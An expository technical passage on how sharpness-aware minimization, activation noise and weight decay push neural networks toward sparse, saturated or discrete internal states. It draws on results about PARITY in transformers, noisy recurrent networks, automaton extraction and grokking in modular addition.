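SAM can also reduce curvature by silencing units, but in experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues, many of the silenced units were off on every training example. They trained a student network with 100 hidden ReLU units to imitate a teacher with three. They measured the student's feature rank, which is the number of principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the hidden activations vary most) needed to cover 99.99% of the variation. The feature rank fell from 19 with ordinary training to 4 with SAM. At the largest ρ, only 10 of the 100 units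 were ever active on the training examples.

The mechanism follows from the ρ‖∇L‖ term. For squared error on one example, ‖∇L‖ is the size of the error multiplied by ‖∇f‖. In a two-layer ReLU network, ‖∇f‖² includes the squared activation of every hidden unit, because a unit's activation is the derivative of the output with respect to its outgoing weight. Part of each SAM step therefore lowers the input to every active unit. If the fit depends on a unit, the ordinary gradient pushes its input back up. The input to a redundant unit can drift below zero on all the examples, and the unit then receives no gradient to reactivate it.

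The overall size of the weights rose with ρ, whereas weight decay shrinks them. SAM is therefore a poor way to prevent extreme magnitudes, although it does simplify the network in another respect.

Results in larger networks were more mixed. In an image classifier with ReLU units along its main path, strong SAM reduced the share of active units in the last block from 100% to 77%. In a vision transformer trained to match images with captions, feature rank fell but the number of active units did not. An MLP-Mixer had a higher rank in its later layers with SAM (477) than without it (301).

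Having fewer active units leaves less to explain, which makes it easier to extract an equivalent program from the student network. A low feature rank alone is less useful because, although the activations vary along fewer directions, each direction may still combine many units. The vision transformer showed no sparsity that lined up with individual coordinates.

### PARITY, which has no robust solution in a transformer

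M(2,2) had an exact version nearby, so pressure against its fine balance could have improved it. For some functions, a given architecture has no such alternative. The best-studied case is PARITY, which tests whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difficulty through average sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped individually, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length n. In the table, MAJORITY tests whether more than half of the bits are ones, and FIRST returns the first bit.

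| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings on which no single flip matters |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | n | None |
| MAJORITY | About √n | Exponentially many |
| FIRST | 1 | None |

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, uses attention to take weighted averages over the positions of a string. In an average of n bits, each bit typically has a weight of about 1/n, so flipping one bit in a long string barely changes the average. To compute PARITY, the transformer has to reverse its answer in response to this small change.

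Layer normalization can supply the amplification. This operation takes the list of activations at one position, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the activations are almost equal, the standard deviation is close to zero, and the division magnifies small differences enormously. Hahn and Rofin take the largest such factor in each layer and multiply the factors together to get the blowup. They prove that

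```
C·mean(blowup²)  ≥  (average sensitivity) / √(n·log n)  −  (a term that vanishes for large n)
```

where C depends on the size of the weights. For PARITY the right side keeps growing with n, so longer strings require larger weights, more blowup or both. For MAJORITY and FIRST it stays bounded.

Amplifying a signal by dividing by a standard deviation close to zero is fragile in much the same way as cancellation, since it requires the activations to be nearly equal. A small random change to the weights spreads the activations out, which returns the standard deviation to an ordinary size and removes most of the amplification.

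Their second main result, Theorem 6, makes this precise. It measures sharpness as the mean squared change in the output when the weights move a distance ρ in a random direction. For a transformer with outputs of +1 and -1 whose width d (the number of activations at each position) is more than 12 times its number of layers,

```
lim (ρ→0)  lim inf (n→∞)  sharpness  ≥  lim inf (n→∞) (average sensitivity)/n  −  (number of layers)·e^(−Ω(d))
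```

The last term shrinks exponentially as the width grows. For PARITY, the ratio of average sensitivity to n is 1, so the sharpness is close to 1 or higher. Replacing every correct answer with 0, halfway between the two options, would cause a mean squared change of 1. Because the limit in n is taken first, any disturbance to the weights, however small, can ruin the answer on long enough strings. For MAJORITY and FIRST, the ratio tends to zero, so the theorem does not imply that their sharpness must stay high.

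Experiments at short lengths followed the same pattern. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with a separate model for each length, and discarded the runs that failed to learn the function. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY, but for the less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude lower and rose little. During training on 25-bit strings, sharpness rose abruptly when the loss fell to zero, then partly declined.

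Weight decay made one part of the problem worse. After the network had learned PARITY, decay kept shrinking its weights, and the blowup grew exponentially to compensate, so the network's computation relied on increasingly extreme amplification.

No set of weights lets a transformer of fixed depth compute PARITY robustly on long strings in a single pass. If weight noise is strong enough to matter at a given length, training therefore has to give up accuracy on PARITY itself, not just a bad way of computing it. This limitation comes from the architecture, since recurrent networks can update a running parity bit by bit, and they learn the task easily and generalize to longer strings.

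### How much of parameter space computes a function

Sharpness describes the neighbourhood of one solution. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) measure how much of the whole space of possible weights computes a given function. They count a function as computed only if the output exceeds a fixed margin on every string.

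Layer normalization usually adds a small constant ε under the square root to avoid division by zero. Any positive ε limits how much the division can magnify differences, and Kövér and colleagues prove that, under this limit, every fixed transformer eventually fails on every non-constant function as inputs get longer. With ε = 0.00001, a common setting, each layer can still magnify differences by a factor of up to 316, which is more than enough for inputs of ordinary length.

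Setting ε to zero removes the ceiling but helps very little. For almost every choice of weights, a transformer with width D and L layers provably has at least N^((D-1)/(2L) - 5) strings of length N on which no single flip changes its answer, once N is large enough. PARITY and FIRST have no such strings. The weights that compute either function at all long lengths therefore have measure zero, just as a line has zero area in a plane. Adding Gaussian noise to all the weights would move a network off this set with probability 1.

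The result for FIRST is new because the earlier theorem did not predict difficulty for a function with an average sensitivity of 1. It also shows that the theory can be far from practice, since transformers learn FIRST reliably at moderate lengths. Hahn and Rofin cite a language model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. For those dimensions, the formula gives about N⁵⁹ insensitive strings, which is more than the total number of strings until N reaches roughly 535. The guarantee therefore cannot apply to shorter inputs, and it may start to apply only at much greater lengths.

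MAJORITY has more than enough insensitive strings for the result not to apply to it. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the set of weights computing MAJORITY has positive volume, and they cite as support that their trained networks learned the function reliably at moderate lengths. Their transformers trained on PARITY did not reach the correct pattern of sensitivities. Both sets of theorems cover encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether transformers that attend only to earlier positions have the same limits.

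A transformer can still find a robust solution to parity if it uses a scratchpad, where it writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, so its sensitivity is 2 at any string length. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way and found that sharpness stayed low and rose little even at lengths around 300. The final answer is still the parity of the whole string, but no step has to detect the effect of one bit among hundreds. A person can also check the entries one at a time, which the single-pass solution does not allow.

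## Activation noise and discrete internal states

A recurrent network needs only one bit of memory to track parity, but its activations can store much more. In exact arithmetic, the digits of a single real number can encode a list of any length, and a network could use them as its memory. Noise on the activations corrupts those digits, starting with the least significant.

### A stack in the digits of one number

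Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, studied an extreme case of this kind of storage. They proved that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. Because the number of units is fixed, the network has to store the tape in its activations. By their count, 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program.

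The construction cuts the tape at the reading position and treats each half as a stack, a list that changes only at its top. Adding a symbol is a push and removing one is a pop. A stack of zeros and ones becomes a single number q between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with the top symbol first. A stored 0 becomes the digit 1, a stored 1 becomes the digit 3, and an empty stack is 0. The units apply a function σ that leaves inputs between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns anything below 0 into 0 and turns anything above 1 into 1. The stack operations are then

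```
push symbol I:       q → q/4 + I/2 + 1/4
read the top:        σ(4q − 2)      1 if the top symbol is 1, 0 if it is 0
check for contents:  σ(4q)          0 if the stack is empty, otherwise 1
pop symbol I:        q → 4q − 2I − 1
```

Pushing 1, 0 and 1 onto an empty stack sets q to 0.75, then 0.4375, then 0.859375. The last value is 0.313 in base 4. To read the top, the network computes 4 × 0.859375 - 2 = 1.4375, which σ clips to 1. Popping that 1 returns q to 0.4375.

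Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 creates gaps in the values q can take. If the top symbol is 0, q lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and if it is 1, q is at least 3/4. A continuous function such as σ cannot jump from 0 to 1, but it can rise from 0 to 1 across the gap between 1/2 and 3/4. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that ordinary binary digits would not allow such simple operations.

The gaps also absorb some noise, but they shrink quickly with depth. Two stacks that first differ in their k-th symbol can be as close as 4⁻ᵏ. If noise shifts q by up to e, the k-th symbol is safe only when e is less than half of that gap, so

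```
safe depth:   k < log₄(1/e) − 1/2
```

With e = 0.001, log₄(1/e) is 4.98, so the stack holds roughly five symbols. The first four are always safe, but the fifth is readable only if the error is small or falls in a harmless direction. Each pop multiplies q and its error by 4, so the error grows from 0.001 to 0.004, 0.016, 0.064 and then 0.256. Reading the top symbol is reliable only when the error is at most 1/8, and the error exceeds that limit after the fourth pop.

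Each additional symbol stored in the stack requires the noise to be four times smaller. A stack of at most five binary symbols has only 63 possible contents, so even a little noise reduces an unlimited memory to a small number of states.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) applies the construction to checking whether brackets balance. One stack holds the unprocessed input and the other holds the unmatched open brackets. Because the input itself sits in a stack, noise of 0.001 would be enough to make this program fail on inputs much longer than five brackets, however shallow their nesting.

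Rounding sets a similar limit, because a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough for 12 base-4 digits. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) raises this objection and adds that gradient-based training seems unlikely to find constructions that exploit arbitrary precision. That is probably right for a complete Turing machine, but packing a few extra digits into an activation is much easier, and the binary-addition network mentioned at the start learned to do it.

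A neural stack can be numerically stable. In *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine*, Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020) describe an architecture that represents the stack explicitly and prove that its state stays close to the correct discrete stack after any number of operations.

### Coarse weights can support fine activations

The digit-encoded stack uses only a few weight values, such as 1/4, 1/2, 2 and 4, and all of its precision is in the activations. Rounding the weights to multiples of 1/4 would therefore leave the stack intact, but activation noise destroys it.

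If a network's weights are whole numbers and its inputs are zeros and ones, every weighted sum is a whole number, and σ turns any whole number into 0 or 1. Such a network is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that picks the next state from the current state and the next input symbol. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognise are called regular languages. The strings with an even number of ones form a regular language, but the strings of n zeros followed by n ones do not, because recognising them requires a count with no upper limit.

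*Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (Šíma, 2021) studies networks between these cases by adding analogue units, whose outputs can take any value between 0 and 1, to a network of binary units.

| Analogue units, with rational weights | What the network can recognise |
|---|---|
| None | Regular languages only |
| One | Some languages beyond the regular ones, but not n zeros followed by n ones |
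| Two | Every language that a deterministic machine with one stack can recognise |
| Three | Everything that a Turing machine can recognise |

These results assume that the number of digits in an analogue state can keep growing during the computation. Šíma notes that if the number of digits were limited, the networks in every row of the table would be no more powerful than finite automata.

### The limits that noise imposes

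Noise, however small, has the same effect as limited precision. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen study systems whose state stays within a bounded region and moves at random after every step. They count a language as recognised if, for some fixed ρ above zero, the system accepts each string in the language with probability at least 1/2 + ρ and every other string with probability at most 1/2 - ρ. Under a mild continuity condition on the noise, only regular languages meet this standard, even if the system has exact real-valued weights and unlimited computing time.

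Informally, this is because noise spreads each state into a cloud. If two clouds overlap almost completely, no later step can reliably tell them apart, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many distinguishable clouds. The formal proof analyses the probability densities and gives an upper limit on the number of states in the equivalent automaton. Maass and Orponen explain that a simpler argument by Casey (1996) fails because it assumes that a bounded region can hold only finitely many separate pieces. Infinitely many separate intervals can fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on.

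Conversely, they prove that for every regular language, some recurrent network recognises the language without errors as long as the noise never moves a unit by more than some fixed η > 0. Bounded noise therefore rules out an unlimited stack, but networks can still implement every finite automaton.

Gaussian noise is more destructive because it has no upper bound. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, show that a network with Gaussian noise at every unit can recognise a language L only if

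```
L = E₁ ∪ U*E₂        with E₁ and E₂ finite
```

U* is the set of all strings over the alphabet, so the language must consist of a finite list of strings, plus all strings that end with one of a finite list of endings. The language "ends with 0" meets this condition, but "begins with 0" does not, although a noiseless network needs only one bit to remember the first symbol. Parity also fails because it depends on every symbol.

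The proof measures how fast the network forgets. Whatever state it is in, Gaussian noise gives it at least some small probability c of landing in a state drawn from one fixed distribution that has nothing to do with its past. Compare two networks with identical weights, different histories and the same next r symbols. Their probabilities of accepting can differ by at most

```
(1 − c)^r
```

For a network to give opposite answers with 75% reliability, the probabilities must differ by at least 0.5. With c = 0.01, (1 - c)^r falls below 0.5 at r = 69, so input from 69 or more symbols ago can no longer decide the answer. The theorem covers any c above zero, but the memory's length depends heavily on how small c is.

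### Why noise drives units into saturation

A network trained with activation noise has to learn internal states that persist despite the noise. With a tanh unit, the simplest way is to use the flat ends of the function, because noise of size n added to the input z changes the output by roughly n times the slope, 1 - tanh²(z), which is near zero there.

| Input z | Output | Slope | Output change for noise of 0.1 |
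|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.42 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.071 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.9993 | 0.0013 | 0.0001 |

A logistic unit, which maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, behaves the same way. In both cases, training that lowers the noisy network's loss tends to move inputs away from the steep middle of the curve. A saturated unit is more reliable but transmits little more than one bit, so the network loses fine gradations.

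Saturation also lets a recurrent network correct errors in its state. For example, a unit that feeds back to itself with a weight of 4 replaces its value h with tanh(4h) at each step, and has stable states near +0.9993 and -0.9993. If noise knocks it from the upper state down to 0.5, the next step brings it to 0.964 and the one after to 0.999. Close to a stable state, each step shrinks an error by a factor of nearly 200, whereas each pop of the digit-encoded stack multiplies it by 4. Both mechanisms use a weight of 4, so the size of the weight is not enough to tell which one a network is using.

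Weight decay discourages discrete states. The unit has two stable states only if its self-connection weight exceeds 1, and larger weights give them a wider margin. Decay shrinks this weight, which moves the unit back towards the steep middle of tanh. Whether discrete states form in such a network depends on the balance between noise, which favours them, and weight decay, which opposes them.

### Automata from noise-trained networks

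Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, built a way around this conflict into their noise. Their network had 20 recurrent tanh units and updated its state by

```
hₜ = tanh( W_xh xₜ + W_hh hₜ₋₁ + hₜ₋₁ ∘ X + b )
```

X is a list of fresh Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1.0, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each unit's noise is therefore proportional to its previous activation. An inactive unit gets no noise, so the regularization can keep it at zero, while an active unit still needs to saturate. The same formula also describes adding noise of fixed size, redrawn at every step, to the weight of each unit's connection to itself.

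The researchers applied an L1 penalty with a strength of 0.0004 to all weights except the biases. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and tends to set unneeded ones to exactly zero. Training ran for 500 epochs (passes through the data) on nine regular languages. Seven were the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages over two symbols. The others were parity and BxA, which contains the strings that start with b and end with a. The researchers also trained networks to add numbers digit by digit in base 2 and base 4. The networks reached 100% accuracy on training and validation data for every task.

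On Tomita 3, which forbids an odd run of b's after an odd run of a's, only four of the 20 units were active, and each of the four was always close to +1 or -1. The network's activation vectors fell into eight tight clusters. From any point in a cluster, the same input symbol always led to the same next cluster, so the researchers could write the network out as a table with eight rows and three columns, one for each input symbol (a, b and a separator between strings). A standard algorithm for merging equivalent states reduced the table to five states, which gave the smallest automaton that recognises the language. The extracted automaton was minimal for every problem they studied.

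The base-4 addition network used six active units and 14 clusters. Only one of its units fed back into the recurrent layer. The carry is the only information that addition needs to keep from one digit to the next, so Oliva and Lago-Fernández conclude that this unit presumably stores it.

Such a network passes the equivalent-program test about as cleanly as a trained network can. The extra clusters show that the program can still have fewer states than the network, since two clusters may play the same role. The carry unit also appears to have a single meaning, but noise does not guarantee this in general.

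Automaton extraction has drawn criticism since the early 1990s because grouping continuous activations into bins can impose states that the network does not have. Stability is a good answer to this criticism, and Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested for it. They trained 20 networks per problem on strings of at most 100 symbols, then ran each network on 100 strings of a million symbols. On Tomita 3 and BxA, accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. A standard LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, began to fail on Tomita 3 after about 300,000 symbols, and much earlier on BxA. The LSTM differed from the other networks in architecture as well as noise, so the comparison cannot show how much of the stability came from the noise.

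In the other test, they started the networks in a known cluster, added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 to the activations, and fed in further symbols. Within a few steps the activations returned to the centres of the correct clusters, even when the noise had pushed some of them outside the range from -1 to +1.

### Noise in training and noise in use

BxA and parity are among the languages that Maass and Sontag proved a network cannot recognize under Gaussian noise. These networks still handled BxA for a million symbols, probably because the noise was off during the tests. Oliva and Lago-Fernández do not say this explicitly, but they report deterministic transitions, and their perturbation test disturbs the state only once, at the start.

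A rough calculation points the same way. To solve BxA, a network has to remember the first symbol to the end. Suppose one unit holds this memory, its input is z on the correct side of zero, and a noise value larger than z flips it. With a noise standard deviation of 1, the flips would come this often:

| Margin z | Average time between flips |
|---|---|
| 3 | 740 steps |
| 4 | 32,000 steps |
| 5 | 3.5 million steps |
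| 6 | 1 billion steps |

The BxA test covered 2 billion steps, so perfect accuracy with the noise on would have required a margin above 6 or several backup units. With the noise off, a margin of 3 is ample.

The theorem and the experiment therefore concern different situations. Maass and Sontag prove that memory eventually fails in a network that is noisy whenever it runs. Training noise only shapes the states, and a network that later runs without noise can use them indefinitely. The table suggests that even with permanent Gaussian noise, memory may fail only on strings far longer than any used in practice, because a modest increase in margin lengthens the memory enormously. The theorem also requires noise that can move every unit from any state, and the silent units in this experiment did not receive such noise.

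### When noise does not produce discrete states

Noise favours discrete states if the task rewards the network for ignoring it, but a task with random outputs may reward the network for using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) trained recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models, systems that switch at random between a few hidden states and produce outputs with different probabilities in each. The trained networks had only one stable point, rather than one per hidden state as one might expect. Noise kept their activity circling through slow regions, each with its own output probabilities, and fast deterministic transitions connected these regions.

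These networks needed randomness, which the noise supplied. Someone who clustered the activations could still label the slow regions as states, but those labels would not show that the computation would stop without the noise.

Recent work on automaton extraction mostly groups hidden states after training, without relying on noise to separate them first. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that output the running parity of a string. The extraction procedure starts from the initial activations, feeds in each possible symbol and records the resulting activations, then repeats this from every new point. If enough points coincide, all transitions eventually lead to points already recorded, and the points and transitions form a finite automaton with the same outputs as the network.

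*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) clusters hidden states to build transducers, which are automata that write an output string while reading an input string. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to very large or infinite sets of input symbols, such as lists of floating-point numbers, and compares its method with an earlier one on the Tomita grammars. All of these methods depend on equivalent states lying close together, an arrangement that training noise produced in Oliva and Lago-Fernández's work. The missing experiment would train one architecture with and without noise, keeping everything else fixed, and count the states each extraction method needs.

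### Noisy channels between agents

The one-bit effect also appears between networks. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of agents to earn a shared reward by sending each other messages. In use, each message had to be 0 or 1. A hard choice between two values gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so during training the agents sent real numbers through a noisy channel:

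```
in training:  message = logistic(m + noise)
in use:       message = 1 if m > 0, otherwise 0
```

Here m is the sender's output, and the noise usually had a standard deviation of 2. The values of m stayed bunched around the middle without the noise but split into two groups with it, so applying the threshold in use changed little.

One task was a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time, at random, and can communicate only through a light switch. They win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has been in the room. For three prisoners, the agents' single-bit protocol was simple enough that Foerster and colleagues could sample 1,000 games and write down the strategy as a short decision tree. From the third day on, the switch showed whether one or two prisoners had already visited.

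Weaker noise let agents send more than one bit of information per message. In another task, each agent saw a handwritten digit and had to tell its partner which of the ten digits it was, which takes four bits. The researchers varied the number of one-bit messages from one to four and compared performance in training with performance after the threshold replaced the noisy channel. At a noise level of 0.5, agents with four messages performed slightly better after thresholding than in training, while agents with one message kept about 0.7 of their training performance. The sender had encoded extra information in the exact value of m, and the threshold erased it. Foerster and colleagues call this over-encoding, and it is a learned, milder version of the digit-encoded stack.

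Their appendix estimates how much a channel can carry. The logistic function distinguishes inputs over a range about 10 wide, and reliable values need to be some six standard deviations apart. At a noise level of 0.5 that is a spacing of 3, so four values fit, or two bits. At a noise level of 2 the spacing would be 12, wider than the whole range. Under the looser criterion that the appendix also uses, two values fit at noise levels above 2, which makes one bit. (One sentence gives two bits for a level of 2, but the spacing rule does not support that figure.)

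The right noise level therefore depends on the task. Weak noise is enough to push m to the ends of the range when extra digits would not increase the reward, but if they would increase it a lot, the network keeps using them until the noise makes them unreadable.

A later method closes this loophole more directly. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning* (Vanneste, Vanneste et al., 2023) compared several ways of training discrete messages. The paper's own variant adds noise to m and applies the hard threshold during training too, but calculates gradients as if the smooth logistic function were used. From the first step of training, the receiver gets only one bit per message, so a single message never has any low digits to exploit. This variant was best or close to best in every environment, and was the only method that failed in none.

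### Scaling up the signal

All of these results depend on units with a limited output range. Without one, a network can keep its fine gradations by making the signal larger than the noise. Multiply a signal x by a before the noise n arrives, and divide by a afterwards:

```
y = (1/a)·(a·x + n) = x + n/a
```

With a = 100, noise of 0.1 leaves an error of 0.001. The same rescaling protects the two-layer cancelling pair from activation noise. For the digit-encoded stack, stretching the range of q from 1 to 1,000 lets it hold about five more symbols at the same noise level.

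Using larger weights in a bounded unit, so that tanh(x + n) becomes tanh(a·x + n), also overcomes the noise, but it flattens x to +1 or -1 and erases its low digits. Scaling therefore produces discrete states in tanh networks, whereas it preserves analogue states in ReLU networks, at least for positive signals.

In one proof, Maass and Sontag take a feedforward circuit of hard-threshold gates, multiply all its weights and thresholds by a large factor γ, and replace the gates with smooth units that level off at -1 and +1. For any noise distribution they consider, a large enough γ keeps the output arbitrarily close to the original circuit's, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. For example, suppose a single tanh unit has a weighted input of size at least 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise rarely exceeds 3, and an output within 0.01 of ±1 requires an input of about 2.65,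 so a γ of 5.7 is enough (3 + 2.65 = 5.65). In a recurrent network, this scaling delays the loss of memory but does not prevent it.

Weight decay makes scaling costly, though less so than one might expect. In the formula above, the two weights are a and 1/a. If the loss is the squared error from noise with standard deviation s, plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, the best scale is

```
a = (1 + s²/λ)^(1/4)
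```

With s = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, a is about 3.2, which cuts the error from 0.1 to 0.03. When λ is small compared with s², halving a requires sixteen times as much weight decay. With moderate weight decay, the network can therefore still reduce the error by increasing a, but only to a limited extent.

Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, measured this escape in trained image and speech classifiers. They added Gaussian noise to the activations after one layer at a time and, for each layer, recorded the noise level at which accuracy had fallen halfway from its maximum to its minimum. To see whether the networks relied on large weights, they trained a second set with every weight clamped between -1 and 1.

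The effect of clamping depended on batch normalization, a common operation that rescales each unit's activations to a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 across a batch of examples. When LeNet-5, a small image classifier, used batch normalization, the average weight in layers with trainable weights was 13 to 51 times as large without the clamp as with it. Without batch normalization, the ratio was between 0.6 and 1.7. Clamping also made the network with batch normalization noticeably less robust, but made almost no difference to the robustness of the network without it.

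A layer can reduce the relative effect of noise by scaling up its output by a factor a. Batch normalization then divides by a, returning the values to their usual size, so the network does not need a small weight to do this. Training with noise still improved robustness in networks without batch normalization, but less consistently.

Limiting individual weights does not always prevent scaling. The last two layers of the network without batch normalization were exceptionally robust even with clamped weights. Borras and colleagues attribute this partly to these layers having many weights feeding few outputs, since small contributions can add up to a large activation.

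Scaling up the weights does not protect a network against multiplicative noise, so Borras and colleagues did not expect this noise to make the weights grow. When they applied it to the activations of all layers at once, no network tolerated a standard deviation much above 1. They also applied it to one layer at a time in networks with batch normalization. In some layers, noise with a standard deviation of 10¹⁰ lowered accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell to chance only when they applied the noise to the last layers.

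The activations after the noise had split into two groups, one around zero and the other just below the noise's standard deviation. Multiplying zero by a random factor, however large, leaves it at zero, while any other value becomes enormous. The network had learned to encode information in whether a unit was on or off, which is about the only distinction that noise of this strength preserves. Borras and colleagues call this self-binarization. It gives an ordinary classifier discrete internal states, but each hidden layer of their simplest network has 64 units and therefore about 10¹⁹ possible on-off patterns, far too many to list in a table like the one for Tomita 3.

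## Weight decay and penalties on description length

Weight decay limits how much a network can reduce the relative effect of activation noise by growing its weights, but it also shrinks the large self-connection weights that hold a tanh unit in one of two stable states. Its effect on fragility therefore depends on what the large weights do in the network, and partly on which of two versions of decay the training uses.

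### L2 penalties and decoupled decay

An L2 penalty changes the loss. Training minimises L(θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ‖², where θ is the list of weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. This adds λθ to the gradient g, so a step of size η gives

```
θ ← θ − η·(g + λθ)  =  (1 − ηλ)·θ − η·g
```

Decoupled decay leaves the loss alone and shrinks the weights in a separate operation:

```
θ ← (1 − ηλ)·θ − η·u
```

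Here u is the direction that the training algorithm computes from g. Plain gradient descent uses u = g, which makes the two versions identical. They differ under Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. With an L2 penalty, Adam divides λθ by the same amount. If one weight usually has gradients of about 1 and another has gradients of about 0.01, the penalty shrinks the first a hundred times more slowly. Decoupled decay shrinks both at the same rate. Adam with decoupled decay is called AdamW, and most of the experiments below use it.

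This difference affects how quickly training removes cancellation. In the one-layer pair with weights of 101 and 100, the loss has no gradient along w₁ + w₂, so an L2 penalty supplies the whole gradient in that direction. Adam then scales this tiny gradient up to a normal step. By a rough calculation with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, removing the cancellation takes a few thousand steps, compared with about 530,000 under decoupled decay or plain gradient descent. For a weight with large gradients from the loss, Adam's division instead weakens the penalty.

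Weight decay penalizes the size of a weight but does not directly penalize its precision. A weight of 0.73 can shrink to 0.365 without losing any of the information in its digits if the next layer's weight doubles to compensate. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well et al., 2025) describes this as a way to "smuggle" information past penalties on size.

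### Norm growth and saturation

Without weight decay, a network's weights often keep growing throughout training. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) measured this growth across 104 checkpoints from the training of T5, a 220-million-parameter language model. The norm ‖θ‖, the square root of the sum of squared weights, grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, while the relative sizes of the weights stabilized.

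Geometry offers an explanation. If δ is the change to the weights in one step, then

```
‖θ + δ‖² = ‖θ‖² + 2·θ·δ + ‖δ‖²
```

When δ is perpendicular to θ, the middle term is zero and every step adds ‖δ‖² to the squared norm. If the steps have constant size, the norm then grows as the square root of the number of steps. In T5, the cosine of the angle between δ and θ peaked at about 0.15 and then fell to nearly zero, which fits this account.

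Decay removes about 2ηλ‖θ‖² from the squared norm at each step, so growth stops when

```
‖θ‖ = ‖δ‖ / √(2ηλ)
```

Approaching this level takes on the order of 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is 50,000 steps with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. Merrill and colleagues trained small transformers with AdamW for one pass through Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At their batch size, that takes only a few thousand steps. Strong decay stopped the growth, but the common setting of λ = 0.01 did not.

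Weight growth pushes a network towards saturation. Merrill and colleagues define the saturated version of a network f as the limit of f(x; cθ) as c goes to infinity. In this limit, tanh units become step functions, and attention heads, the parts of a transformer that take weighted averages over positions, put all their attention on the highest-scoring position or split it equally among ties. If every weight grows at the same rate, the trained network provably approaches this limit.

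To test how closely real networks resemble their large-weight limit, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared the internal representations before and after. The cosine similarity in the final layer was at least 0.9 for the language models T5 and XLNet, and 0.65 for RoBERTa. Randomly initialised versions scored about zero, except for T5. Several transformers with 38 million parameters reached 1.00. In those trained on newspaper text, most attention heads either attended to about one position or averaged over every position available.

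Saturated attention heads are easier to translate into an equivalent program than heads with intermediate attention weights. Saturation also removes some fragile solutions that weight decay does not. For example, a saturated LSTM can count but cannot store a stack in the digits of its memory. Strong decay would presumably keep a network further from saturation, because it stops the weight growth that leads to it. Merrill and colleagues did not measure saturation in their weight-decay runs, so this is an inference.

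### Modular addition

The best-known case in which weight decay accompanies a readable solution is addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to zero at 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low before climbing to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

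The trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of ωa and ωb, where ω = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It multiplies and adds these values to obtain the sine and cosine of ω(a + b).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(ω(a + b - c)) and adds the results over several frequencies.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

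A solution that uses several frequencies is much less fragile than one that uses a single frequency. With a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or 0.9985, so an error of 0.2% can change the result. With the network's five frequencies at equal strength, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6. A single frequency would need an amplitude of about 1,560 to give the same lead of 2.4. This helps explain why a penalty on weight size can remove surplus frequencies without reducing the network to a single frequency.

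To check the account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, which reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the test loss. Most hidden units also each responded to a single frequency. The network therefore comes close to passing the equivalent-program test, and its units have fairly clear individual roles.

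Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorization of the training pairs, formation of the circular mechanism and a cleanup in which weight decay removes what remains of the memorization. Test accuracy jumped during the cleanup, after the mechanism had formed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar account of the later stages. While the gradient from the loss is still making the weights grow, decay prunes unnecessary frequencies. Once that gradient has faded, decay alone completes the cleanup and the weight norm falls.

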